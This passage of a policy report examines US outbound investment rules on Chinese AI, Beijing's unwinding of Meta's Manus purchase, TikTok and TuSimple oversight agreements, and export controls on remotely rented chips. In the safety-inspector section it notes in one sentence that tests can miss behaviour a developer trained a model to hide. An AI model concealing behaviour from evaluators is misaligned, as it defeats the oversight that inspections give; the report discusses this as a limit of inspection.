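There is little evidence on how much American money the rules have kept out. For the period before the rules, the Treasury used data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. From 2021 to 2023, 180 American investors made about 318 investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology, or roughly 106 a year. The Treasury considers this a lower bound and tripled it when estimating the cost of the rule.

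The only official figure for the period since is the number of notices. The Treasury Department received about 100 in the first 21 months, or about 57 a year, from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals.

The number of notices can't be soundly compared with the PitchBook count, which would suggest a fall of nearly half, or with the tripled estimate, which would suggest a fall of more than 80%. PitchBook counted deals across whole industries, while the notices leave out banned deals that investors abandoned, deals in small AI systems that need no notice, and exempt purchases. They also leave out deals that investors should have reported but didn't. The Treasury has been watching for those, and its inquiry into Benchmark's investment in Manus is a known example. The figures also don't separate AI from chips or give dollar amounts, so a billion-dollar investment counts the same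 as a small one.

Even an accurate count of deals before and after the rule would not isolate its effect. President Biden signed the underlying order in August 2023, almost 17 months before the rule took effect, so some investors may have pulled back early. Others may have left because of Chinese policy or poor returns. A better test would compare American investors with European and Gulf investors in the same kinds of Chinese firms, since most European and Gulf investors do not face the American rule.

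Such a comparison would also help show whether the rule deprives Chinese developers of money or only changes where it comes from. The Treasury said in 2024 that it could not estimate how far investors from other countries would replace Americans. MiniMax's backers include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, so at least some firms can raise money elsewhere, though it may not come with the same contacts and advice. Congress has told the executive branch to encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. It has also required a report on enforcement by June 2027, which may contain better figures.

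The Treasury's estimates for reading the rule, checking deals and filing notices total between $4.2 million and $9.2 million a year for all investors combined. The larger cost is the deals that Americans give up, which the Treasury did not estimate.

### Owners and models

Investment screening can determine who owns an AI firm, but neither the American outbound rule nor the draft sets standards for how the firm builds or tests its models. Suppose two Chinese labs each train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One checks whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon and fixes any problems it finds, while the other releases its model without checking. American investors cannot invest in either lab. Testing does not make the first lab eligible for American investment, although under the current rule it could have stayed eligible by using less computing power.

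The rule bans investment in AI intended for weapons design, and its lower threshold for biological data probably reflects a worry about biological weapons. But it works by withholding American money, so a lab that finds another investor can still train the same model. The notices would not help a safety regulator much either, since investors do not have to report test results or accidents. Under the draft, even these notices would stop for AI, because there would be no legal AI deals left to report.

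Defenders of screening can reply that a review gives officials a chance to attach conditions. CFIUS regularly does so, and imposed conditions on 25 notices in both 2024 and 2025, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). In principle, such a mitigation agreement could require an American lab with a Chinese shareholder to deny the shareholder access to its model weights and let outside experts test its security.

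This reply works for some deals, but it doesn't turn screening into a safety regime. CFIUS looks for national security risks from a foreign investor, so an equally careless lab with only American owners would face no conditions. A lab that needs no foreign money can avoid them too. CFIUS has also used conditions less often, clearing about 15% of transactions with them in 2023 and about 8% in 2024. Current American policy is to stop using open-ended agreements for investments from rival countries, the investments that matter most here. Dechert notes that the decline began before that policy and that its cause is unclear from the data.

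US officials do not normally review American investments in Chinese labs, so they have no approval to attach conditions to. The closest thing is an exemption that the Treasury secretary can grant when an investment serves the national interest. The secretary could perhaps ask for safety tests in return, but an American fund with a small stake might be unable to make the lab run them.

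## What did China's reversal of the Meta–Manus deal show?

Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as market research or building a website. Its founders built it in China, moved the company to Singapore and sold it to Meta, the owner of Facebook, for about $2 billion. Four months later Chinese officials ordered both sides to undo the sale, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again. The case is a good test of how far Beijing can enforce its orders outside China, because when the order came Manus was based in Singapore, had an American owner and stored its data outside China.

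### Benchmark's investment

The company behind Manus began in 2022 as Butterfly Effect, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Its first product was a browser extension that let people use several AI models through one interface, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). It launched the Manus agent by invitation only in March 2025, and videos of it at work spread quickly. In April, the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment.

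The US Treasury soon asked Benchmark whether the outbound investment rule, then a few months old, covered the deal. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the inquiry followed criticism of Benchmark from people in the American tech industry. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury, because several law firms had advised that it didn't need to. They reasoned that Manus had no AI model of its own and was not a Chinese company.

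Manus relied on other firms' models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba. Its engineers fine-tuned some of them, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular job. Benchmark's lawyers argued that such a company does not advance AI in China. Semafor was less sure, because many recent gains in AI have come from how developers use a model after training it. The rule depends on what a firm develops, and substantially modifying someone else's model can count as development. It is hard to describe a customer of Claude as developing it, since the customer has no access to the model's weights. Fine-tuning a downloaded model comes closer to development.

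The computing thresholds might not have protected Benchmark either. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters passes the notice threshold of 10²³ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens of training. If the original developer's training counts towards the total, a start-up could cross the threshold by adapting a fairly small model.

The claim that Manus was not Chinese looks weaker. Benchmark's lawyers pointed to the Cayman parent and to employees in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. But a Cayman registration only keeps a company from counting as Chinese under one of the rule's tests. Manus announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). If the founders were still running the company from Beijing when Benchmark invested in April, its principal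 place of business was in China and the rule treated it as Chinese. It could also have counted as Chinese by ownership if the founders and their Chinese backers together held at least half of the shares. Those backers included the technology group Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm.

In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its core staff to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations, laying off employees there. In principle, the move should not have changed Manus's status at the time Benchmark invested, but it seems to have helped, if Rhodium Group is right about the Treasury's difficulties. Benchmark kept its stake until Meta bought the company.

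### The sale, the summons and the order

Meta's purchase of Manus closed on 29 December 2025. A Meta spokesperson told Nikkei Asia that Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would end its services and operations in China (Fortune, 2025). This was a good answer to American critics such as Senator John Cornyn, who had attacked Benchmark for investing in Manus, but it must have confirmed the fears of officials in Beijing who worried about losing a promising AI company.

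China's Commerce Ministry opened a review in January 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both travelled from Singapore, where they lived. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country.

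The evidence for the exit ban is decent but narrow. Many outlets repeated a *Financial Times* report that relied on three unnamed people. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter. The *Financial Times* reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the ban.

On 27 April the NDRC published a one-sentence decision that blocked the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and required the parties to unwind the deal. It gave no reasons. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

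### Why Beijing used its investment review

The office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment made the decision under measures enacted in 2021, which are roughly the Chinese counterpart of CFIUS. The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investments that may affect national security, in defence and in "important sectors" such as information technology, internet services and key technologies. The NDRC can review deals that nobody reported to it, and can attach conditions to a deal or ban it. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says this was the first time China had used the measures to reverse a completed deal.

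Chinese officials could have used other laws, some of which the Commerce Ministry had publicly raised. They could have asked whether Manus had needed a licence under technology export controls to take its software and know-how to Singapore, or what user data had left China, under the rules on cross-border data transfers. But, as O'Melveny points out, neither set of rules deals with who owns a business or lets officials unwind a sale. Officials could have used them to punish Manus for the move, but Meta would still have owned it.

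Competition law gives officials power over mergers, including some too small to need a filing, and press reports suggested that Beijing considered using it. The market regulator would have needed evidence that Meta's purchase harmed competition, which would have been hard to find because Manus had launched nine months earlier and had many rivals. It would also have had to publish a reasoned decision after a long review. Under the investment measures, the NDRC needed to publish only one sentence, which it did 119 days after the deal closed.

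Nobody outside the government knows the legal theory behind the reversal. Meta bought an offshore group and promised to close the group's remaining business in China, so it is not obvious what the foreign investment in China was. The NDRC may have treated the purchase as an indirect investment in the original Beijing business. The law firm O'Melveny thinks officials wrote "project", where one would expect a company's name, to look past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. That is plausible, but one word is weak evidence. Order 837, in force since July, would give officials a more explicit legal basis in a similar case today.

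### How the companies separated

When the order came, Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and Tencent and HSG had received their share of the sale price. In early June, Meta cut off Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta also told its own employees to stop using Manus's agent, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

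Early investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to a person close to the company cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's old stake and became the largest shareholder.

On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent and would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, the day Meta's purchase closed. Users had until 23 August to make copies. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in some parts of the world but did not name them, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The separation plan still needed final approval from regulators led by the NDRC, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição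 de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese report on the *Financial Times* story. It also reported that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September the founding team was running Manus as an independent company.

In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested. Manus has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China so that it can list in Hong Kong, but will not start that process before 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Manus also plans to hire in China again,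 according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026).

Manus probably now counts as more Chinese under the American ownership test than it did when Benchmark invested. That would make it harder for American funds to invest again, especially if the Treasury's draft ban takes effect. The outcome suited both Washington, which wanted American money out of Chinese AI, and Beijing, which wanted to keep Americans from acquiring it.

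### Why Meta complied

An NDRC order has no force of its own in California, Singapore or the Cayman Islands. Meta could have gone to court or ignored the order, but within about five weeks it was separating the two companies' systems.

The ban on the founders leaving China is the most obvious explanation. Manus had no large model of its own, so much of what Meta had bought was a team and its product, and two of the team's leaders were stuck in a country where Meta had promised to run no Manus operations. The timing also fits, since the reported plan to let the founders leave came in the same month as the announcement of the separation. But Chinese officials routinely stop people from leaving during an investigation, as Gordon notes, so the ban may have begun as ordinary procedure. The founders also could not have reversed the sale alone, because Meta owned the company. They could only plead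 with Meta and look for a buyer, as they seem to have done.

Meta's business interests in China may also have mattered. Facebook and Instagram are blocked there, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad, and Beijing could make that difficult. This would be a powerful threat, though its role here is a guess. Meta's statement after the order mentioned only the law and its hope for a resolution, but a company under this kind of pressure would have little reason to disclose it.

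The investors' role is better documented. A sale can't be unwound unless someone takes the company back, and without Tencent and the others Meta might have had to close Manus or leave its future unresolved. Tencent does most of its business under Chinese regulators and would have found it hard to refuse them. But it may not have needed persuading, because the investors could buy Manus at the old price even though the company had grown. Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, citing The Information, reports that annualised revenue rose from $100 million at the time of the sale to between $400 million and $500 million by June.

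That price also made it easier for Meta to give in. Meta lost a fast-growing business, but it reportedly got its money back, and its engineers kept what they had learned in five months of working with the Manus team. If Beijing wanted to keep Manus's methods from an American rival, the order came late. Meta went on to step up its own work on agents, which produced an app called Muse.

The investors probably best explain how Meta and Manus could separate in a few months, and the founders' position probably best explains why neither company delayed. The order might have met much more resistance if Meta had faced a loss of $2 billion or if the founders had been in Singapore.

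### Does moving abroad still work?

Many lawyers and commentators concluded that moving abroad does not put an AI firm with Chinese origins beyond Beijing's reach. O'Melveny advises clients to assume that any such venture may remain within it, wherever the venture is now. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, saw the reversal as a signal that Beijing would act to prevent the loss of talent, data and capital in fields such as AI, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). On this reading, Manus had done nearly everything a founder could do to leave China before the NDRC reversed the sale. It had moved its headquarters and core staff, cut its Chinese workforce, stored its data abroad and found a buyer that promised to remove the Chinese owners.

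On a narrower reading, the case depended on Xiao and Ji flying to China when they were summoned. If they had declined and stayed in Singapore, the NDRC could have published the same sentence, and it would still have had some influence over Tencent and perhaps over Meta. But the founders would have been at work, and Meta would have had less reason to hurry. Xiao and Ji would have had to give up visits to China for years, perhaps for good, which is a serious loss for someone with family there.

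The Manus case can't settle which reading is right, because the founders returned to China before the order came. A case in which founders refused to return would be more informative. For now, it seems reasonable to distinguish Beijing's legal claim, which is broad and doesn't depend on where anyone lives, from its ability to enforce that claim, which depends on the people and assets it can reach. Banyan, the invented company from earlier sections, would be an easier target than Manus because officials could pressure its Beijing laboratory without summoning anyone from abroad.

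Some founders may respond by starting their companies abroad, as Gordon suggests. That would help them more than moving late, as Manus did, but it wouldn't protect them on trips back to China. Since September, new border rules have expressly allowed officials to stop citizens who break technology export rules from leaving the country.

### What the order left out

Beijing's order dealt with who could own Manus. It set no rules for the agent itself, such as required tests, a duty to report accidents or limits on what the agent may do for its users. Most customers could keep using the same product throughout the separation. Shortly before the October funding announcement, Manus released a new version with a feature called Cue, which can give agents an email account, a phone number and a digital wallet with a budget that the user sets. An agent that can spend money and contact strangers raises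 safety questions that the NDRC's decision did not address.

This was partly a choice. The 2021 measures let officials attach conditions to a deal, so in principle the NDRC could have let Meta keep Manus on terms that included outside testing. It may not have been able to justify such terms, since the measures concern national security and testing might not have addressed concerns about who controlled the technology. The NDRC also had two senior executives present for questioning and unable to leave the country, an advantage few safety regulators have with a foreign company. It could have asked them how they tested the agent and what had gone wrong with it, but the reported questions were about investment rules.

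The separation may have made a later safety investigation harder. If the agent had made a serious mistake while working for one of the affected users between January and August, Manus's record of it could have been lost in the deletion, leaving only any copy the user had kept.

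## Can a government supervise or split a firm with staff in a rival state?

Manus and Meta had worked together for only a few months when the NDRC ordered them to separate. A firm that has had engineers in both countries for years is much harder to split, so officials sometimes try to supervise it instead. American officials did this with TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, but turned down a far more elaborate supervision plan from TikTok. Congress then told TikTok's parent to sell the American business or lose access to the American market.

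### TuSimple's agreement

TuSimple had its headquarters in San Diego and staff and partners in China. CFIUS investigated it around the time of its Nasdaq listing in April 2021, because Sun Dream, part of the Chinese technology company Sina, owned 20% of TuSimple's shares. The case ended in early 2022 with a mitigation agreement, a contract in which a firm accepts security duties and monitoring so that the government will allow an investment to remain.

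Sun Dream promised not to buy more shares or replace its two departing directors, according to FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends*. TuSimple promised to limit access to certain data and adopt a technology control plan, which normally sets out who may see which designs and code. It also had to appoint a security officer and a security director, who would chair a new security committee of the board. The committee was meant to keep technology created in the United States away from the company's Chinese operations. TuSimple also had to regularly meet with and report to the agencies that monitor compliance for CFIUS, according to Yicai Global's *TuSimple to Shed Two Chinese Board Members at US Gov't Request*.

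About a week after signing a US national security agreement, TuSimple was sending data to Foton, a Chinese state-owned truck maker, and it continued until its deadline for complying with the agreement six months later. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this based on hundreds of pages of correspondence, according to *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China after US national security agreement*. The data included brake, steering and sensor specifications, chip details and the driving software's source code, according to a summary by AllMind. CFIUS investigated and found that the sharing had not technically broken the agreement. TuSimple paid $6 million over other infractions without admitting fault, and a co-founder denied sharing prohibited information, according to ZeroHedge's *A Chinese Self-Driving Car Company Stole A Massive Trove Of US Data*. The China Project (2023) noted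 that the company's obligations were not public, so outsiders can't check which ones it failed to meet.

The six-month grace period probably explains why CFIUS found no breach. A company needs time to separate its computer systems and staff, but if the limits on sharing don't apply during that time, it can hand over the technology the agreement is meant to protect. CFIUS could have banned transfers from the day of signing and allowed extra time only for the reorganisation.

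The $6 million was also small beside the $60 million that CFIUS fined the phone company T-Mobile in 2024. Cooley's *As CFIUS Announces Significant Penalties, Companies and Investors Confront a Shift* (2024) calls that fine the largest in the committee's history and reports that T-Mobile had failed to prevent and report unauthorised access to sensitive data. Even a large fine might have had little effect on TuSimple, because a firm leaving a market has less reason to fear that market's regulators. The company later closed its American operations, auctioned its trucks and left Nasdaq.

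### TikTok's offer

TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is a Cayman company with large operations in China. It brought TikTok to the United States in its current form in 2018, after buying a similar app called Musical.ly. CFIUS examined the purchase, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets. ByteDance sued, and the court paused the case in 2021 so that the company and the Biden administration could negotiate.

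TikTok submitted its last proposal, part of a plan known as Project Texas, in August 2022. The federal appeals court in Washington described its terms in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). A separate American unit would manage the app's security, and the government would approve the unit's key managers. The software company Oracle would store American data and inspect the source code, including the algorithm that chooses each user's videos. In some circumstances, officials could order TikTok to shut down the American platform, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch".

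The plan did not stop all data from reaching ByteDance. It divided the data into three tiers:

- Protected data, such as passwords and most personal information, would stay with the American unit except under limited-access procedures.
- Excepted data could go to ByteDance. This tier included encrypted usernames, phone numbers and email addresses, certain technical fields, and anything users had agreed to share.
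- Public data, such as published videos, could also go to ByteDance.

American officials rejected the plan mainly because some user data would still flow to China and ByteDance could still influence the American platform. They also doubted that ByteDance and the new unit would comply in good faith, and thought the government lacked the visibility and resources to check. According to TikTok, a Treasury official told the company in March 2023 that a solution would require ByteDance to sell the platform and move the source code out of China (Fortune, 2024).

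The amount of code was part of the problem. ByteDance had put it at 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for the Windows operating system, according to a government declaration quoted by Complete Music Update (2024). At 1,000 lines an hour each, 1,000 reviewers would need about a year to read it all once, and ByteDance's engineers would keep changing it during that time. AI tools can now read code much faster than people, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2022. The objection about good faith is harder to answer, because a more detailed agreement would still depend on people whom the officials didn't trust.

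TikTok went ahead with parts of the plan anyway, including the American unit and Oracle's hosting.

### Congress orders a sale

In April 2024 Congress passed a law against distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance divested it. The ban applied to companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle as well as to ByteDance. A sale would count only if the president determined that it left no foreign adversary in control of the app and ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users.

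In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before its ban on TikTok took effect. The government had argued that China might collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw, but the Court's opinion relied only on the concern about data. Chinese law can require ByteDance to help with intelligence work and give the state access to its data. According to the government, ByteDance had also refused to stop sending Americans' data to China to train the algorithm.

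TikTok argued that disclosure rules, limits on data sharing or its proposed agreement would have been enough. The Court said Congress did not have to choose the mildest remedy, and it gave weight to the government's evidence that data sharing would be hard to monitor. The justices asked whether Congress had acted reasonably on the evidence, so the ruling does not establish that monitoring can't work. They had about a week after oral argument to decide.

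Justice Gorsuch came closer to the stronger claim in a separate opinion. He noted evidence that Chinese agents would not fear American penalties and that investigators might be unable to detect violations in such large and complex software. He added that an effective ban on data exports might require the government itself to monitor Americans' data, which could raise its own constitutional problems.

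### The joint venture

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump, who returned to office the day after the deadline, issued a series of orders delaying enforcement. In a letter to Apple, the Department of Justice irrevocably gave up any claims the government might have had against the company for serving TikTok. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025), law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the government's legal theory as a radical one that lets presidents nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers.

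ByteDance and a group of investors completed a deal for a new joint venture on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each own 15%. According to TechInformed, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1% and ByteDance owns 19.9%, which leaves 5% for other new investors. ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. The venture describes itself as majority American-owned, but American ownership through Oracle, Silver Lake and the other new investors is at most 35%, so the majority depends on investors who also have money in ByteDance.

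ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American data. ByteDance subsidiaries handle advertising, e-commerce and marketing, and the chief executive of its global TikTok business sits on the venture's seven-member board. According to Fortune (2026), the structure largely follows Project Texas and differs mainly in ownership.

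Retraining a recommendation algorithm on new data changes the numbers it has learned, but not necessarily the code that determines what it measures and tries to maximise. If ByteDance's engineers keep supplying code, the venture still has to inspect every update.

China's export rules gave Beijing a say in the sale. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell, Chinese ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance develops the algorithm in China, so it could no longer transfer the algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's permission, even if Washington forced a sale of the business. The rules cover licensing as well as outright sales, so the 2026 arrangement probably needed approval too. Trump publicly thanked President Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal".

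A clean split would have been difficult even with Beijing's permission. TikTok told the appeals court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the code and would need ByteDance software tools that the law barred them from using. TikTok was fighting the law at the time and had an interest in making a split sound impossible. A rival group led by the businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion for a deal meant to satisfy the law, $6 billion more than the winners paid, according to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by the lawyer Brendan Ballou for three people challenging the joint venture.

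One challenger is a former ByteDance employee who owns shares in the company, and the others own shares in TikTok's competitors. They allege that the venture still shares engineers, AI models and office software with ByteDance. They also say its new data scientists need help from ByteDance staff, some in China, to write searches of American data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging. The court has not ruled on these claims. The government argues that the challengers sued too late and suffered no injury that a court can remedy. In July 2026 the court left that question to the judges who will hear the main arguments, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

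Meanwhile the executive branch has relaxed its precautions. A 2022 law bans TikTok from government devices if ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides the app. In July 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which concludes that the new version falls outside the ban. The opinion interprets "owned" to mean a controlling stake and treats the venture's retraining as a reason not to call ByteDance the developer. It relies heavily on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for the facts about the venture's independence. The White House budget director then lifted the ban in August and notified federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

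Also in August, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a children's privacy case. Of this, $100 million was to end a 2019 order that required independent monitoring of its data practices, according to Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026), which draws on the *New York Post*. A Justice Department official defended the settlement by saying TikTok was no longer the same company. The change of owners thus became a reason for less outside monitoring, although the appeals court is still considering whether the owners have really separated.

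### What a monitor would notice

Suppose an analyst in California searches American users' data to find out why an advertising tool is failing, and an engineer in Beijing asks for the results to fix the bug. The database access log shows an authorised employee, an approved tool and a sensible reason. A monitor might notice if the analyst sent an unusually large file, or one that contained individual locations instead of totals. But if the analyst pasted a few rows into a work chat, the database log would show nothing odd.

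Work chats may be very important to monitor. A former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, told the *Post* that TikTok's internal messaging system had exposed Americans' Social Security and bank account numbers to staff in China. The Justice Department's lawsuit didn't include this claim, so no court has tested it. The journalists' evidence in TuSimple's case also came from correspondence. A monitor who checks only databases and code could miss both kinds of transfer. Reading staff messages would require a large team and would expose a lot of private information to the monitor.

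A regulator would normally want an inspector with no stake in the result. Under Project Texas, Oracle was to be TikTok's trusted outside monitor. Oracle now owns 15% of the company whose code it is supposed to guard, so it could lose money by reporting a violation serious enough to get the app banned, although hiding one could damage its reputation.

Whether monitoring is enough when key engineers answer to another state depends largely on what the monitor is trying to prevent. If a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing each improper transfer, and the chances are independent, it has about an 88% chance of noticing at least one out of twenty. That could be enough to expose a habit and punish the firm. But it does little to prevent the first transfer, and nobody can recall data or source code once a rival state has a copy. The chances also may not be independent, since engineers who know that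 nobody checks the chat system can use it for every transfer.

For secrets of that kind, the sceptics seem largely right. The best protection is to keep the data away from those engineers altogether, which is hard when they also maintain the product. The case for partial access is stronger where harm builds up over time or the firm can still correct it, as with many safety problems. An inspector who finds half of an AI model's dangerous faults has made it safer, provided officials don't treat the inspection as proof that no others remain.

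### Uses for a safety inspector

Some of these arrangements could help a safety inspector. Suppose Banyan, which has most of its engineers in Beijing, had to give an independent American host a copy of each model it offered to Americans. Inspectors could test whether the model helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons without travelling to China. They could also compare digital fingerprints of the weight files to confirm that customers were getting the tested version. They would not have to read 2 billion lines of code, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. But tests can miss a behaviour that someone has trained the model to hide, and the training records that might reveal it would still be in Beijing.

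A security director like TuSimple's could have the right to see every safety test and a duty to report failures to the regulator. The fine on T-Mobile shows that officials can punish a firm for failing to report as well as for the original lapse. The power to shut down a model would also be useful if Banyan runs it on its own servers, but not if people have already downloaded its weights.

Inspectors would still depend on employees to tell them what the files leave out. The former ByteDance employee in the TikTok case is suing under a pseudonym because he has close family in China and fears the Chinese government would retaliate against them. An engineer at Banyan who wanted to report a hidden accident could face the same risk. An American regulator could keep the engineer's name secret but could do little to protect relatives in China.

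## Can export controls reach chips and models used in a third country?

American export law applies to American chips wherever they are, including those that Chinese developers use to train some of their models in countries such as Malaysia. The data centres that house these chips often belong to neither an American nor a Chinese company. Malaysian officials can enter the ones in Malaysia, whereas American inspectors cannot enter Banyan's laboratory in Beijing without China's consent. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese firms large amounts of computing power. In many cases, American AI companies can still sell those firms access to finished models.

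### Training on American chips abroad

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chinese companies could no longer import the chips directly and reportedly turned to South-east Asia to lease computing power (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A company with no Chinese parent buys the servers, installs them in Johor, southern Malaysia, and sells time on them. A Chinese developer's engineers in Beijing can then upload their data and code, run the training and download the finished weights without any chip entering China.

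The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 opinion that the export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions predate the large language models that now make rented computing so valuable.

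The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap in November 2023, when its ultimate-parent test for chip exports took effect. Under that test, Alibaba could not freely buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company. In January 2025 BIS moved the test into a broader rule, which it then announced it would not enforce, and some exporters wondered whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the test still applied. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

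The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a customer of Nvidia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but running them in Johor for Alibaba was probably lawful under the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

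In late November the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It listed one of them, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, although the Malaysian government pointed out that it is an Indonesian company with no data-centre business in Malaysia. Megaspeed also has a listed subsidiary in Thailand.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding now, but BIS may revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council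 on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The rule controls the supply of chips to the data centre. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty also covers a later change of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local hospitals and then decides to rent them to Alibaba, it may need a licence, even if it bought them second-hand.

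The United States bases its legal claim on the chip, wherever it is located. BIS kept an older provision that applies American export law to certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the new control applies however small the American part of a finished server is. This claim is hard to fit into the usual grounds for regulating conduct abroad, since the operator, the building and perhaps the factory are all foreign. Operators still have a strong reason to comply because they want to buy more chips.

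"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so it takes the same number of chips. Nvidia's newer B300 performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 60,000, and it takes about 200 of them.

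At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Banyan's model from the section on investment screening, which took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would need about 15 weeks. A model at the outbound investment rule's 10²⁵ threshold would need more than a year, and few developers would wait that long. The remote-access rule therefore mainly restricts the largest training projects and still allows smaller models and experiments.

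To stop operators from splitting a large cluster into small ones, BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The table applies the threshold to invented customers, assuming the operator has no other Chinese customers and no exceptions apply.

| Customer and chips rented | Computing power (TPP) | Above the threshold for a licence? |
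|---|---|---|
| Shanghai developer, 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| Shanghai developer, 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Shanghai developer, 500 H100s at each of two unconnected sites | 7.9 million each | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company, 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | Yes |
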